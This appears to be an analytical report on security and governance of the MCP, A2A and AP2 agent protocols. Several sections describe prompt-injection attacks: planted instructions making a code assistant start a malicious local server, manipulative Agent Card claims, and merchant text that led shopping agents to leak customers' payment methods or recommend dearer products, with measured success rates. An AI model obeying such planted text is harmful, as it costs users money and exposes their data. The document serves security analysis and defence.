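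In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation. Anthropic, Block and OpenAI co-founded the fund with support from Google, Microsoft, AWS, Cloudflare and Bloomberg (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Anthropic promised that MCP's governance model would "remain unchanged". The move made it harder for one company to control the protocol, but it didn't add a security reviewer. In April 2026 the Core Maintainers added an engineer from AWS, which sells agent products that use MCP.

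The current Model Context Protocol rules are stricter than those of July 2025, and some of them probably postdate the July 2026 version. A SEP needs a sponsor, normally the working group for its subject, and a working prototype that reviewers can run. The sponsor then opens a seven-day vote, and the proposal passes only if more than half of all Core Maintainers vote for it. If the text changes materially during the vote, it goes back to review.

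Since 2026, SEP-2484 has also required an accepted proposal that changes how the protocol behaves to have a conformance scenario, a set of tests tagged with the proposal's number. A file must link every MUST and SHOULD in the proposal to a test or to a recorded reason for having none, and the reference implementation must pass the tests. For SEP-2468, such tests can show that an assistant rejects the wrong issuer, but not whether sending the issuer's name should have been compulsory.

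Every SEP must have a section on Security Implications, even if the author thinks there are none. Unlike the IETF's RFC 3552, MCP's rules on SEPs don't list attacks that authors must consider. Lauber's section is three sentences long. In it, she refers readers to RFC 9207 and notes that the assistant must record the expected issuer in advance and compare the names exactly. She doesn't discuss an honest server that sends no name, although she explains elsewhere in the proposal why she allowed for that case.

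The rules don't require an outside audit or a reviewer independent of the authors at any step. A working group can sponsor a proposal by one of its own members, and the sponsor who reviews it acts for that group. Core Maintainers can vote on proposals they wrote themselves. They consider the prototype, the benefit to users, community support, and fit with the roadmap and design principles. Security isn't a separate criterion, though a maintainer could vote against a proposal because of it.

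SEP-2468 did get expert attention. Lauber thanked seven people, including Parecki, for reviews and discussion, and the mechanism had already gone through the IETF and a formal proof. A mechanism invented for MCP would lack that history and would get expert review only if suitable experts took an interest. At the IETF, the Security Directorate normally supplies a reviewer, though sometimes late.

The records of authorization changes are also incomplete. The Model Context Protocol's proposal index lists SEP-2468 and SEP-2207 but not the other four authorization SEPs, so a reader can't use it to find what their authors wrote about security. The maintainers deprecated Dynamic Client Registration through an ordinary pull request, although the current rules give changes to how authorization works as an example of what may need a SEP.

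Some review comes from outside the Foundation. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group hosted by the standards consortium OASIS, has a white paper on MCP security. *Update MCP Security Whitepaper for 2026-07-28*, by the contributor imolloy, lists the passages to revise for the new version. The white paper can help companies deploy MCP safely, but its writers have no vote on the specification.

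### Ten weeks of testing

The Model Context Protocol's maintainers locked the release candidate for the July version on 21 May 2026 and published the final text on 28 July. The announcement of the candidate described the ten weeks in between as time for developers to try the changes on real workloads. The maintainers of the main software development kits (SDKs), the code that most developers build on, were to add support for the new version. Anyone who found a problem could report it. The announcement included no threat model and didn't ask anyone to attack the design.

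The July version also removed sessions, which had maintained a continuing connection between client and server, so many developers had to rewrite their servers. Hyrax's *MCP 2026-07-28 Goes Stateless* (2026) warned that developers deleting the old session code might accidentally remove a check on the token's audience. Hyrax sells a tool that looks for such mistakes, but the concern is reasonable because the version that strengthened authorization also required developers to change the code around it.

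Little about security seems to have changed between the release candidate and the final release. The candidate announcement and the final Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement both include the issuer check, and both only encourage authorization servers to send their names. The final announcement adds the formal deprecation of Dynamic Client Registration, which is an improvement. But the maintainers had already marked it as deprecated in the Model Context Protocol draft before the final release, and they didn't attribute the decision to anything testers found. The early feedback they mentioned was about moving old software to the new version.

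### How many servers use OAuth

Improvements to MCP's authorization rules protect only people whose software follows them, and MCP spread quickly while those rules were still changing. *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* (Soria Parra, 2025) reported more than 97 million SDK downloads a month and 10,000 active servers in December 2025. By July 2026, the main SDKs alone had close to half a billion downloads a month. Downloads include automated builds and repeat installations, so they greatly overstate the number of developers, but they still grew rapidly.

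Developers adopt new versions more slowly. In January 2026, two months after the November version came out, Stack Overflow (2026) described the June version as more widely implemented. A server built to the June rules may be sound in most respects, but those rules contain no instruction to send the issuer's name.

The only available figure for OAuth itself is hard to interpret. Hyrax reports that a survey by the security company Astrix found OAuth on only 8.5% of MCP servers, but it took the number from a Microsoft team that had cited the survey, and gives neither the survey's date nor its sample size. Hyrax also treats the remaining 91.5% as unprotected, and wrongly says that OAuth has been mandatory for web-based servers since November 2025.

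Some of those servers may have had good reasons not to use OAuth. Under the specification, local programs should not use MCP's OAuth rules, so a sample with many local programs would show low OAuth use even if every developer complied. A server that offers a public list of hotels also has little need for authorization. A more useful survey would count only servers that hold private data and accept requests over the web, and report how many of them check that each token was meant for them.

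## The Model Context Protocol: the dispute over starting local programs

MCP's OAuth rules don't cover servers that run on the user's own computer. The dispute over those servers is about how an assistant starts them.

Suppose the traveller keeps her calendar in a file on her laptop, and a small program that can read the file acts as the MCP server. Her assistant's settings name the program to run for each local server and the arguments to pass to it. The assistant gives these to an MCP software development kit, which starts the program. The assistant and the program then exchange messages through standard input and output, the ordinary channels by which programs read and write text. The MCP term for this arrangement is stdio.

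The kit doesn't check what the program is before starting it. Cantina, a security company that examined the code, found that the official Python and TypeScript kits read the program's name and arguments from the entry and launch it directly, with access to much of what the assistant can reach. The kit then tries to communicate with the program as an MCP server. If it isn't one, the kit reports an error, but the program has already run.

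### Who writes the entry

If the traveller writes the entry herself, the kit gives her no new power, because she could have started the same program by typing its name. Penligent, another security vendor, points out that developers' tools have launched local programs for decades.

The danger comes when a product lets somebody else choose the program. For example, a company might run an assistant on a web server with a settings page where visitors can add MCP servers. A visitor who fills in the form then decides what runs on the company's machine. A product is therefore safe only if everyone who can add a server is already entitled to run programs on that computer.

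An outsider may not need a form to start a program. Prompt injection can lead an assistant to edit its own settings, and a public directory of MCP servers can list an entry that names a harmful program. MCP's maintainers understood the risk. Cantina quotes the notes of their meeting on 31 March 2026: "STDIO = arbitrary local binary execution."

### What OX Security found

Two weeks later OX Security, which sells software for finding vulnerabilities, published a study of products with this mistake. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, the researchers started with GPT Researcher, an open-source research assistant. Users could add a local MCP server by supplying a command, and the machine hosting the assistant ran any command they supplied. The researchers first blamed a library from LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, and then traced the behaviour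 to the official MCP code. They then read the source code of other products, tested live services, and made more than 30 reports to vendors and maintainers.

OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* describes several ways an attacker could get a product to start a local program. Some products, including GPT Researcher and LangFlow, had settings pages that a stranger could use without a login. Letta AI and DocsGPT offered only remote MCP servers on their web pages, but the software behind the pages still accepted requests to start local ones. Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in assistant, would add and start a new server after reading a planted instruction, without further action by the user. Cursor, Claude Code and similar tools required at least one click. Their makers didn't consider this a vulnerability, because the user had approved the change to the settings file, even if she didn't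 know what it was.

The researchers also submitted a harmless test entry to 11 directories of MCP servers. Nine published it, GitHub rejected it and Cline did not respond, according to BD TechTalks' *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. The result is good evidence that the directories barely reviewed submissions, though it doesn't measure how many developers would have installed the entry.

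The advisory lists twelve CVE numbers, which identify entries in a public register of software vulnerabilities, for products in the study. It also lists five that other researchers had obtained for related problems. None of the seventeen is for the MCP specification or an official kit. OX Security's shorter summary, *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, gives the status of ten products: three had patched the problem, one had added a warning, and six had only received the report.

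The study's large numbers need more care than its list of products.

| Figure | What it is | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| 6 live platforms | A count of services on which the researchers ran commands | Says little about how common the problem is |
| 7,374 public servers | A count from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines | Far more machines than the researchers describe testing in detail |
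| 150 million downloads | Apparently a sum over three packages | Counts repeat installations, and says nothing about whether outsiders can reach the entry |
| Up to 200,000 instances | An extrapolation | About 27 times the Shodan count, with no derivation in the summary |

flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post, supplies the exact Shodan count and the download figures: 73 million for the official Python kit, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP. These add up to 152 million. LiteLLM and FastMCP depend on the Python kit, so one installation can count twice.

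Press coverage made the estimate sound firmer. VentureBeat dropped the "up to" from its headline, *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, and changed the figure to 200,000 developers in the article. Smimite, in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, called the technical finding narrower than a casual reader might assume from OX's headline. OX also had a commercial interest, since it announced in its summary that its products now detect the pattern. The vulnerabilities in named products are nonetheless real, and several vendors fixed them.

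### Anthropic's reply

OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026. Anthropic had issued no standalone public statement when VentureBeat covered the dispute in May, so the available accounts of its reply are second-hand. In the fullest account, which flyingpenguin quotes from OX's report, Anthropic called the behaviour an explicit part of how stdio servers work and said "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". VentureBeat attributed only the word "expected" directly to Anthropic and noted that the rest of the reported position, including the view that developers must check their own input, came from OX.

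ITPro reports another statement to OX, in which Anthropic rejected the finding because it "requires explicit user permission for the file change". That answer is reasonable for a coding assistant that asks before editing its settings. It doesn't fit GPT Researcher's settings page, where the person giving permission could be the attacker, or Windsurf, where OX found that no approval was needed.

Anthropic changed its security policy after OX's first report to advise caution with stdio adapters, according to ITPro and flyingpenguin. By July 2026 the Model Context Protocol project had published a longer explanation of why the kit does not try to protect the assistant from a malicious local server. Such a server can already run any code once someone has started it. Anyone who wants isolation has to provide it, because the kit's stdio transport "is not a sandbox". This reasoning is sound, but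 it covers only what happens after someone has chosen the program, and OX's complaint was about who gets to choose it.

### Would restrictions in the kits work?

Flyingpenguin lists the four changes OX asked for. The kits would launch only programs described in a manifest, instead of accepting any command. They would block high-risk programs by default. Developers would have to set a flag marked as dangerous before using arguments that vary at run time. Directories would require manifests signed by developers with verified identities.

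A kit can't determine from a program's name whether the program is safe. Many local servers are Python scripts, so their entries name Python, which runs whatever script the arguments point to. The kit also can't determine who chose the name, because it receives the same text whether the developer wrote it into the code or a stranger typed it into a web form.

Flowise, a tool for building AI workflows, had already tried starting only programs on an allowlist and stripping special characters from the input. OX's researchers got past both measures in one step, because a permitted program could itself start others. Upsonic's allowlist failed in the same way. Flyingpenguin, whose author promotes his own tool for securing agents, takes this as proof that leaving protection to developers doesn't work. The failure counts equally against OX's proposal, since the same allowlist in an official kit would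 have had the same weakness.

Even a list of permitted programs without that flaw would leave the server's own code unchecked. A software developer commenting below Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* argued that an attacker who supplies both the entry and the server can name a permitted program and hide the harmful code in the server. VentureBeat considered Anthropic's strongest technical argument to be that filtering would either break stdio or move the attack down a layer.

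A stricter list would contain complete commands. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* suggests that developers fix each command in advance and let users pick from the list. Cantina recommends much the same. This would have stopped the attack on Flowise, and it suits a hosted product that needs a dozen known servers. As a default in every kit, however, it would prevent the traveller from connecting a calendar program she wrote herself. She would need a way to add it to the list without also letting her assistant edit the list.

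The flag is OX's most practical proposal. Letta AI and DocsGPT accepted local servers that their web pages never offered. If the kit had required a flag to start them, the products' developers would probably have noticed the feature and perhaps left it off. The flag would not make a command safe, some developers would presumably set it without thinking, and existing products would break until someone added a line of code. Anthropic's reported objections to filtering don't apply to the flag, because the kit would not have to evaluate any command. llmist's *MCP Security* documents an allowlist in a third-party kit, so a restrictive default is at least possible to build.

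### SEP-1024 and the question of consent

Nine months before OX published, *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) proposed a rule on starting local programs. The proposal, SEP-1024, is now final and applies to assistants that offer one-click installation of a local server. Before running anything, the assistant must show the user the exact command with all its arguments, warn that it may be dangerous, and wait for approval. Visual Studio Code and Cursor already had consent dialogs.

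Delimarsky acknowledged that users may approve a malicious command anyway and a skilled attacker can make one look legitimate. More fundamentally, consent helps only when the person who sees the prompt is the person at risk. On a public settings page, the attacker would see the warning and click "approve". The Windsurf user was the person at risk, but she hadn't started a one-click installation, so SEP-1024 doesn't clearly cover her case.

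| How an outsider reaches the entry | Consent prompt | List of program names | List of complete commands | Local servers off by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public settings page (LangFlow) | No help | Weak | Strong | Little help if the product needs them |
| Hidden option in a web service (Letta AI) | No help | Weak | Strong | Probably strong |
| Assistant edits its own settings (Windsurf) | Helps if the user reads it | Weak | Strong if the assistant can't edit the list | Little help once the user turns them on |
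| Malicious entry in a directory | Helps if the user recognises the danger | Weak | Depends on who vets the list | Little help once the user turns them on |

SEP-1024 changed the requirements for assistants but did not change the kits. There is no sign that a later version changed the kits' default. In August 2026, the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* still required the consent prompt (MUST) and recommended sandboxing (SHOULD). A sandbox restricts which files and network connections a program can use, so it would limit the damage in every row of the table. The guidance describes stdio as "not inherently vulnerable", but warns about proxy services that start local programs on behalf of a web page.

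The Model Context Protocol index of proposals from November 2026 lists no later proposal with a title about launching local servers, although the index is incomplete. In July, MCP Playground, which offers a scanner for MCP servers, still said that the kits start programs without validation or an allowlist.

### Who owns the flaw

When OX reported the behaviour, the maintainers at each level gave a reason not to change it. LangChain said the application's author must check untrusted input. FastMCP said the MCP specification calls for starting a program. Cursor pointed to the user, who has to accept the edit. Each answer makes some sense on its own. LangChain can't detect where an application got its input, and FastMCP would stop working with existing local servers if it refused to start them. But none of these answers does much to help the person whose computer an attacker takes over.

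Stdio is safe when the right person writes the entry, but neither its description nor SEP-1024 forbids a product from letting a stranger supply the command, as GPT Researcher's settings page does. That seems to be a design flaw, but the specification could keep the mechanism and add a rule that a product MUST NOT accept an entry from anyone who isn't already entitled to run programs on that machine. None of OX's four requests was for such a rule. It wouldn't stop a careless developer, but it would establish that a product with an open settings page is at fault, and the kits could keep starting whatever program a legitimate user names.

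Under the project's procedures, the maintainers of the affected code make the first decision about a report. An earlier version of the *Security Policy* for the Model Context Protocol's Python kit directed reports to Anthropic's programme on HackerOne, a service that handles vulnerability reports. By April 2026, the protocol's instructions told researchers to report through the kit's own GitHub repository. Under the project-wide policy, maintainers who receive a report check whether other official kits have the same problem. If they trace the problem to the specification, they discuss it with the specification's maintainers.

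Ownership was already divided when OX made its report. Anthropic had given MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation a month earlier, but Tom's Hardware noted that it was still responsible for the official kits. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026) quotes Caitie McCaffrey, an MCP maintainer from Microsoft, as saying at a panel in early April that "no one protocol is going to solve all security challenges". Her statement is true but doesn't settle which layer should deal with a particular weakness.

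MCP now has a Security Interest Group, open to anyone, that assesses incoming threats and passes them to whichever group is responsible for the subject. Its charter covers the isolation of stdio programs and ways to verify what an assistant launches, but excludes hardening guides for individual products. The charter doesn't give the group power to overrule maintainers who call a behaviour intentional. A researcher who disagrees with them can submit a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP), but the Core Maintainers decide on that too.

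The public register lists the problem separately for each affected product. A developer who looks up the official kit before building on it will therefore find none of OX's twelve entries under the kit's name, and could easily build another product with the same problem.

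## Agent2Agent: what the specification requires and what it leaves open

Once the traveller's assistant has chosen a hotel, it has to deal with another company's agent. A2A, the protocol for that exchange, is designed so that neither agent has to reveal its memory, tools or reasoning. This lets competing products work together, but each side has to take much of what the other does on trust.

### From Agent Card to finished booking

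Under version 1.0 of the A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the hotel booking would go roughly like this.

1. The assistant looks for the hotel's Agent Card at a standard address on the hotel's website, in a registry of agents, or in its own settings. It has to trust whoever gave it the address.
2. The card lists the agent's name, description, skills, web address and login methods. The hotel wrote all of this, and nobody else has to check it. The assistant's AI model reads the descriptions as text, so a card can also carry a prompt injection.
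3. The assistant obtains a credential, such as an OAuth access token, by some route outside A2A and attaches it to every request. The hotel's agent has to trust the issuer. The assistant should check the website's security certificate, which is evidence that it has reached the right domain but not that the hotel is honest.
4. The assistant asks for three nights. The hotel's agent replies at once or opens a task and reports progress. The assistant can't see what the agent does with the traveller's details or who else receives them.
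5. The hotel's agent may pause to ask for more information or for permission to use another service. The assistant has to judge whether the request is genuine.
6. The agent returns its results, such as a booking confirmation, and marks the task as completed. The assistant has to trust that there is a room behind the confirmation.

### From Google's launch to version 1.0

Google launched A2A in April 2025 with more than 50 partner companies. Auth0, a login company that worked with Google on A2A's authentication, was already asking some of the difficult questions: how a user consents to what an agent does for her, how the receiving agent can verify that she is allowed to do it, and how to limit an agent to the permissions its task needs.

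Google transferred the project to the Linux Foundation in June 2025. Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) names Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow as founding members and dates version 1.0 to March 2026. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* calls version 1.0 the first stable specification, so companies had been building on unstable versions for eleven months. In a talk listed by AGNTCon + MCPCon Europe (2026), two maintainers described a deliberate choice of "maturity over reinvention".

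The table compares version 1.0 with version 0.2.1 of the A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*.

| Subject | Version 0.2.1, May 2025 | Version 1.0, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption in production | Required | Required |
| Checking a caller's credentials | Required, by the login method on the card | The same |
| Declaring a login method | Optional, but omitting it is "not recommended for production" | Optional |
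| Signing the Agent Card | No field for a signature | Agents MAY sign; clients SHOULD check a signature before trusting a card |
| Limits on what a caller may do | Left to each agent, with advice to grant as little as possible | Agents MUST check every request against limits they set themselves |
| Extra credentials needed during a task | The client sends them in a later message | They go directly to the agent that needs them, unless the parties arrange otherwise |

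The rule on limits became much stricter, and the hotel's agent must now show each client only the tasks that client may see. But the hotel still decides who may see what, so the protection depends on the hotel's own policy.

### The reviews of spring 2025

Outside review began within weeks of the launch. On 30 April, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, published *Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework* (Huang and Habler, 2025). *Threat Modeling* lists threats and countermeasures for each of seven layers of an agent system, from the AI model to the wider community of agents. Huang and Habler based their risk ratings on judgement rather than measurement.

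They warned that an attacker could publish a card with a trusted company's name and logo. Their countermeasures included signed cards, a trusted registry, signatures on every message, and mutual TLS, in which both sides present certificates. Version 1.0 made signed cards possible but not compulsory. It also lets clients find agents through a registry but doesn't require them to, and it doesn't require agents to sign messages.

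*Proposal for Improving Google A2A Protocol* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, May 2025) describes six weaknesses in how A2A handles sensitive data. In its example, an assistant booking a holiday gives the booking agent a payment token that stays valid for hours or days. The assistant also reads the user's whole calendar, including her medical appointments. The paper proposes seven changes, including tokens that expire within five minutes, narrower permissions, explicit consent, and payment data that bypasses intermediary agents.

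Louck and colleagues argued from earlier research and from security failures in other systems, such as flaws in GitLab and Apple software. These examples make the risks plausible, but none was an attack on A2A. Version 1.0 partly adopted the idea of bypassing intermediaries, as extra credentials now normally go straight to the agent that needs them. It sets no maximum token lifetime and only recommends changing credentials periodically. A single limit would be hard to choose for a protocol that serves both weather queries and hospital records. The specification leaves signed consent to a purchase to extensions such as AP2.

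### What a signed card proves

The hotel puts the text of its card into a fixed format and signs it with a secret key. The signature identifies the key and may include a web address where the assistant can fetch the matching public key.

Suppose an attacker copies the card, replaces the hotel's address with his own, signs the result with his own key, and includes a link to that key. An assistant that follows the link will find the signature valid. To detect the forgery, the assistant must already know which keys belong to the hotel. Version 1.0 allows assistants to keep a list of trusted keys but doesn't require it. According to a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, the official software kits include functions for signing and checking cards, but developers have to connect them.

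A genuine signature also doesn't show that the hotel's claims are true. In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) looked for manipulative claims on real cards. They probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid cards. Two people labelled each card from its text alone and, after discussing ten disagreements, classed 282 as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. The malicious card, for a cryptocurrency analysis service, included the claim that its agent "should be the top recommendation". Someone is therefore already trying to influence how other agents choose, although this is far from theft.

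The count of 310 is probably well below the number of agents in use. The probe could not detect agents on private networks, and the researchers discarded any card that lacked a particular field, which excluded 0.2.1 cards.

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also tried using AI models to screen the cards. GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 untrustworthy cards and wrongly flagged 14 of the 282 benign ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but wrongly flagged 129 benign cards, which would make it nearly useless as an automatic filter. Across nine models, detection rates on 260 artificial cards written to deceive ranged from 25.8% to 92.3%. Screening could help an assistant avoid some bad agents, but if a specification relied on it, protection would vary greatly by model.

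### Flaws that remain when everyone complies

Palo Alto Networks' *Safeguarding AI Agents*, a review that credits a Google coordination team, attributes A2A's security risks to how companies implement and use it. In *A2ABreak*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion after looking for attacks that would still work if everyone followed every rule in version 1.0 and switched on every optional safeguard.

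The researchers used AI models to extract 929 statements from the specification and build a map of 37 states that an exchange can be in, with 76 possible moves between them. The models then searched the map for harmful sequences and proposed 17 flaws. An automated check rejected one. Three of the researchers examined the other 16, confirmed 11, and discarded a duplicate and four attacks that existing rules prevented. They reviewed only the flaws the models had proposed, so the number of missed flaws is unknown.

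One of the 11 involves contexts, which group related tasks into a continuing conversation. If the traveller has discussed her dates and passport details with the hotel's agent, another customer who learns the context's identifier could open a new task in it and receive answers that draw on her conversation. Lotfi and colleagues found no rule against this because they read the required access checks as covering only tasks. Version 1.0 actually applies those checks to "tasks and other resources", so a careful developer might well block the attack. But the rule is unclear about who owns a context, so another developer could reasonably allow it.

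Another finding is that agents can advertise skills they don't have. This is true, but it's hard to count against A2A in particular, since any business can lie about its services. The researchers suggest that a third party could vouch for an agent's skills, but accept that this wouldn't guarantee how the agent behaves.

They built formal models of three flaws, including these two. In each model, a computer search found an attack despite A2A's existing protections, and the proposed fix prevented it. The researchers told the A2A project about the context flaw and a problem with chains of agents. The project's steering committee replied, and by September 2026 it was working with the researchers on changes to the specification.

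### Who approves a release

The A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Governance* gives the steering committee eight seats, all held by technology suppliers: Google, Microsoft, Cisco, Amazon Web Services, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM Research. No bank or hotel has a seat, though either might have to absorb the loss from a bad booking.

The committee issues releases and sets the policy for reporting security problems. It tries to reach consensus but can vote. At a meeting, half the members must be present and a majority of those present decides, so three votes can be enough. An electronic vote outside a meeting needs five votes.

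A2A's governance rules don't require a security review before release or give an independent reviewer a vote. The committee could still ask for a review, and its dealings with Lotfi and colleagues suggest that it takes outside reports seriously. The A2A Project's *Extension and Binding Governance* requires an official extension to have the committee's recommendation, an open-source licence and a working implementation, but not a security review. MCP's rules require every proposal to discuss security. *A2A Requirements in Enterprise* (Zhang, 2025) proposes stricter business requirements to the IETF.

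### A task passed through three agents

A2A deliberately leaves much to other standards. The A2A Project's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* says the protocol treats agents as ordinary web applications so that companies can use their existing security tools and expertise "instead of inventing new, proprietary standards". MCP's history supports this approach, since its maintainers fixed most of its authorization problems with existing OAuth standards.

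The approach works well between two agents, but the hotel might take payments through a third company's agent that has the traveller's card details.

1. The traveller tells her assistant to spend no more than €600.
2. The assistant logs in to the hotel's agent and passes on the booking with the limit.
3. A criminal controls the hotel's agent. It logs in to the payment agent with its genuine credentials and requests €6,000.
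4. The payment agent confirms that the hotel's agent may request charges of that size, and takes the money.

Both connections were encrypted and both callers proved who they were. The payment agent checked the hotel's permissions, as the specification requires, but had no way to check the traveller's. Web applications often pass requests along in a similar way, but usually inside one company that sets the rules for every step, whereas here three companies each apply their own rules.

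A related problem arises if the payment agent needs another credential. Its request can travel back through the hotel's agent and the assistant to the traveller. Version 1.0 recommends that only the agent that made the request be able to use the credential, but Lotfi and colleagues point out that the request doesn't record which agent that was. The traveller sees a request from her own assistant and can't tell which agent originally made it.

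*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) reports a test of a possible remedy on a simulated medical insurance claim. The claim passed from a client to a patient's agent, a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent. Each caller signed its request, and a protected record of the original authorization travelled with the claim. The added checks stopped 14 of 15 attacks, such as changing the amount or replaying an old request. The remaining attack gave the hospital's agent an extra permission. It succeeded because the system checked which agents had handled the claim, but not whether one had passed on more authority than it received.

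A separate test was closer to the hotel example. The agents protected the authorization record with a shared secret key, so any agent that could check the record could also rewrite it. A dishonest hospital agent raised the maximum payment from €120 to €9,000, and its request passed every check. If the patient's side had signed the record with a key that nobody else held, the hospital's agent could have read the limit but not changed it. The checks took about 5 milliseconds, excluding network time, so speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

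The designers could have required protection of this kind without new cryptography. OAuth Token Exchange, a standard from 2020, lets a service obtain a token that records whom it is acting for, and Lotfi and colleagues recommend building on it. It would be harder to get the three companies to agree on who issues the tokens and how to express a limit such as "€600 for three nights in Lisbon". The traveller could also use a payment card with a €600 limit, which would prevent most of the loss without any change to A2A, but it would not restrict which agents receive her passport details.

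## Agent payments: AP2, Verifiable Intent and the FIDO Alliance

A2A leaves signed consent to extensions, and AP2 is the extension for payments. In the hotel fraud, the payment agent charged €6,000 because it could not check the traveller's €600 limit. AP2 is meant to give payment companies a copy of the user's spending limit that the agents in between can't change. SET, a 1990s card protocol, had shoppers sign their orders in a similar way.

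### Running shoes by Friday

Suppose a runner tells her shopping agent to buy running shoes for under $120 by Friday, then goes to work. AP2 records her permission in signed documents called mandates. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the shop. A Payment Mandate covers what it may pay and goes to the companies that move the money. Each has an open form, which sets limits before a specific purchase is chosen, and a closed form, which covers one specific purchase.

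Following AP2's *Flow Examples*, the purchase would go like this.

1. The agent drafts both open mandates: one pair of running shoes in her size, under $120, valid until Friday night.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code with no AI model involved, shows her the drafts. She confirms with a fingerprint, and the surface signs both mandates with her key. They also name the agent's public key, so that no other program can use them.
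3. While she is at work, the agent finds a pair for $119. The shop sends it a signed checkout that states the item and the price.
4. The agent fills in the closed mandates and signs them with its own key. Both contain a hash of the shop's checkout, a short code that would come out differently if anyone changed a character of the text.
5. The agent sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to the credential provider, the company that holds her card details. The credential provider checks the signatures and the limits, then issues a payment token for this purchase.
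6. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandates to the shop, which compares them with the checkout it signed and with her limits.
7. The shop's payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this checkout and takes the money. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires all these checks to run in ordinary code, even at a company that uses an AI agent to handle its messages. If the runner stayed at her screen, she would approve the $119 checkout herself and wouldn't need the open mandates. The shop or the credential provider can also ask her to return and approve the final purchase if her limits don't settle whether it is allowed.

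AP2 also lets the company that provides the agent sign with its own key instead of the user's. The shop and the credential provider then have to trust that company's word that the user agreed.

### What the signatures catch

| Attempt | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| Someone raises the price after the shop has signed | The hash in the closed mandates no longer matches the checkout |
| The agent tries to buy a $140 pair | The credential provider finds that the amount exceeds her limit |
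| The agent tries to buy on Saturday | The open mandates have expired |
| A thief copies her open mandates | The thief doesn't have the agent's secret key |
| Someone attaches her payment approval to another cart | The Payment Mandate contains the hash of a different checkout |

These protections are strong, but they don't reliably stop the agent from buying two pairs. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* forbids an agent to sign a second purchase under the same open mandate until it has a receipt rejecting the first. The same document classes every agent as a potential attacker, and an attacker would ignore this rule. Credential providers, card networks and payment processors may refuse the second purchase, but AP2 doesn't require them to. Unless one of them does, a hijacked agent could spend $119 several times on one approval.

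### A poor pair for $119

Suppose the shop sells a good pair for $85 and a poor one for $119. In the description of the poor pair, the shop falsely claims that the maker has discontinued the $85 model and replaced it with this one. The agent acts on the claim and buys the $119 pair.

The runner signed the limits, the agent signed the purchase, and the shop signed the checkout. Every check succeeds because the hashes match, the shoes are running shoes in her size, they cost less than $120, and Wednesday is before the deadline.

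AP2's designers expected such attacks. Their security document assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and relies on the user's limits to keep the damage from a bad purchase "strictly bounded". Here the runner overpays by $34, or loses up to $119 if the shoes are worthless. But the limit applies to each buyer separately, so the shop's total gain is not capped. If the same sentence steered 10,000 agents, the shop would take an extra $340,000 without exceeding anyone's limit.

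The signed records might even count against her. In a dispute, the mandates and receipts can serve as evidence of what each party saw and approved. Hers would show that she authorised running shoes for under $120. They probably wouldn't include the false sentence, because AP2 doesn't require anyone to sign the catalogue text that the agent read. AP2 leaves the rules for resolving disputes to others.

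### Tests of shopping agents

Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta published the first prompt-injection tests of AP2 in *Whispers of Wealth* (January 2026). They built a shopping agent on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, following AP2 version 0.1, and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. With honest product descriptions, the agent never ranked an irrelevant product first. When one description contained a hidden instruction to rank that product first, the agent did so in all ten trials. In a separate test, a dishonest user asked for other customers' data and got some in two of ten trials. The samples were tiny and covered a single shopping request, so the results show that the attacks are possible but are weak evidence of how often they would work.

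In September, the researchers who had criticised A2A's handling of payment data the year before published a larger study, *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026). They ran Google's unmodified sample code for version 0.2 with Gemini Flash-Lite models and tested three attacks through text that a dishonest merchant controls.

| What the planted text gets the agent to do | Trials | Success rate |
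|---|---|---|
| Look up another customer's payment methods | 50 | 90% |
| Sign off a cart with altered items, prices or payee | 50 | 56% |
| Recommend the dearer of two genuine products | 90 | 73.3% |

The researchers reached the first two rates by rewording the attacks over three rounds. Rewording alone raised the success rate of the payment-method attack from 32% to 60% and then 90%. A merchant could do the same, so the final rates are a fair measure of what a persistent attacker might achieve, though not of what shoppers encounter today.

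The attack on the runner causes a more expensive product to be recommended. It contains no instruction, only a false claim about stock or about which product replaced which, so training a model to ignore planted instructions doesn't help much. The attack worked in 73.3% of trials on the successor to the sample code's default model and in 23.3% on the default itself. The rates for seventeen Google models ranged between those two figures. The attack worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 41.1% of trials and on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 1.2%. Claude Opus 5 often avoided the error by offering to check availability with the merchant. A model can therefore be trained to resist the attack, but AP2 has no rule about which model an agent uses.

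Louck and colleagues also tested Google's consumer assistant. It rejected the false claim in all eight trials when they pasted it into the chat, but followed it in 7 to 12 of 12 trials, depending on the wording, when it found the claim on a web page. With the claim removed, the assistant never chose the more expensive product. The web-page result matters more because shopping agents get their product descriptions from shops' pages.

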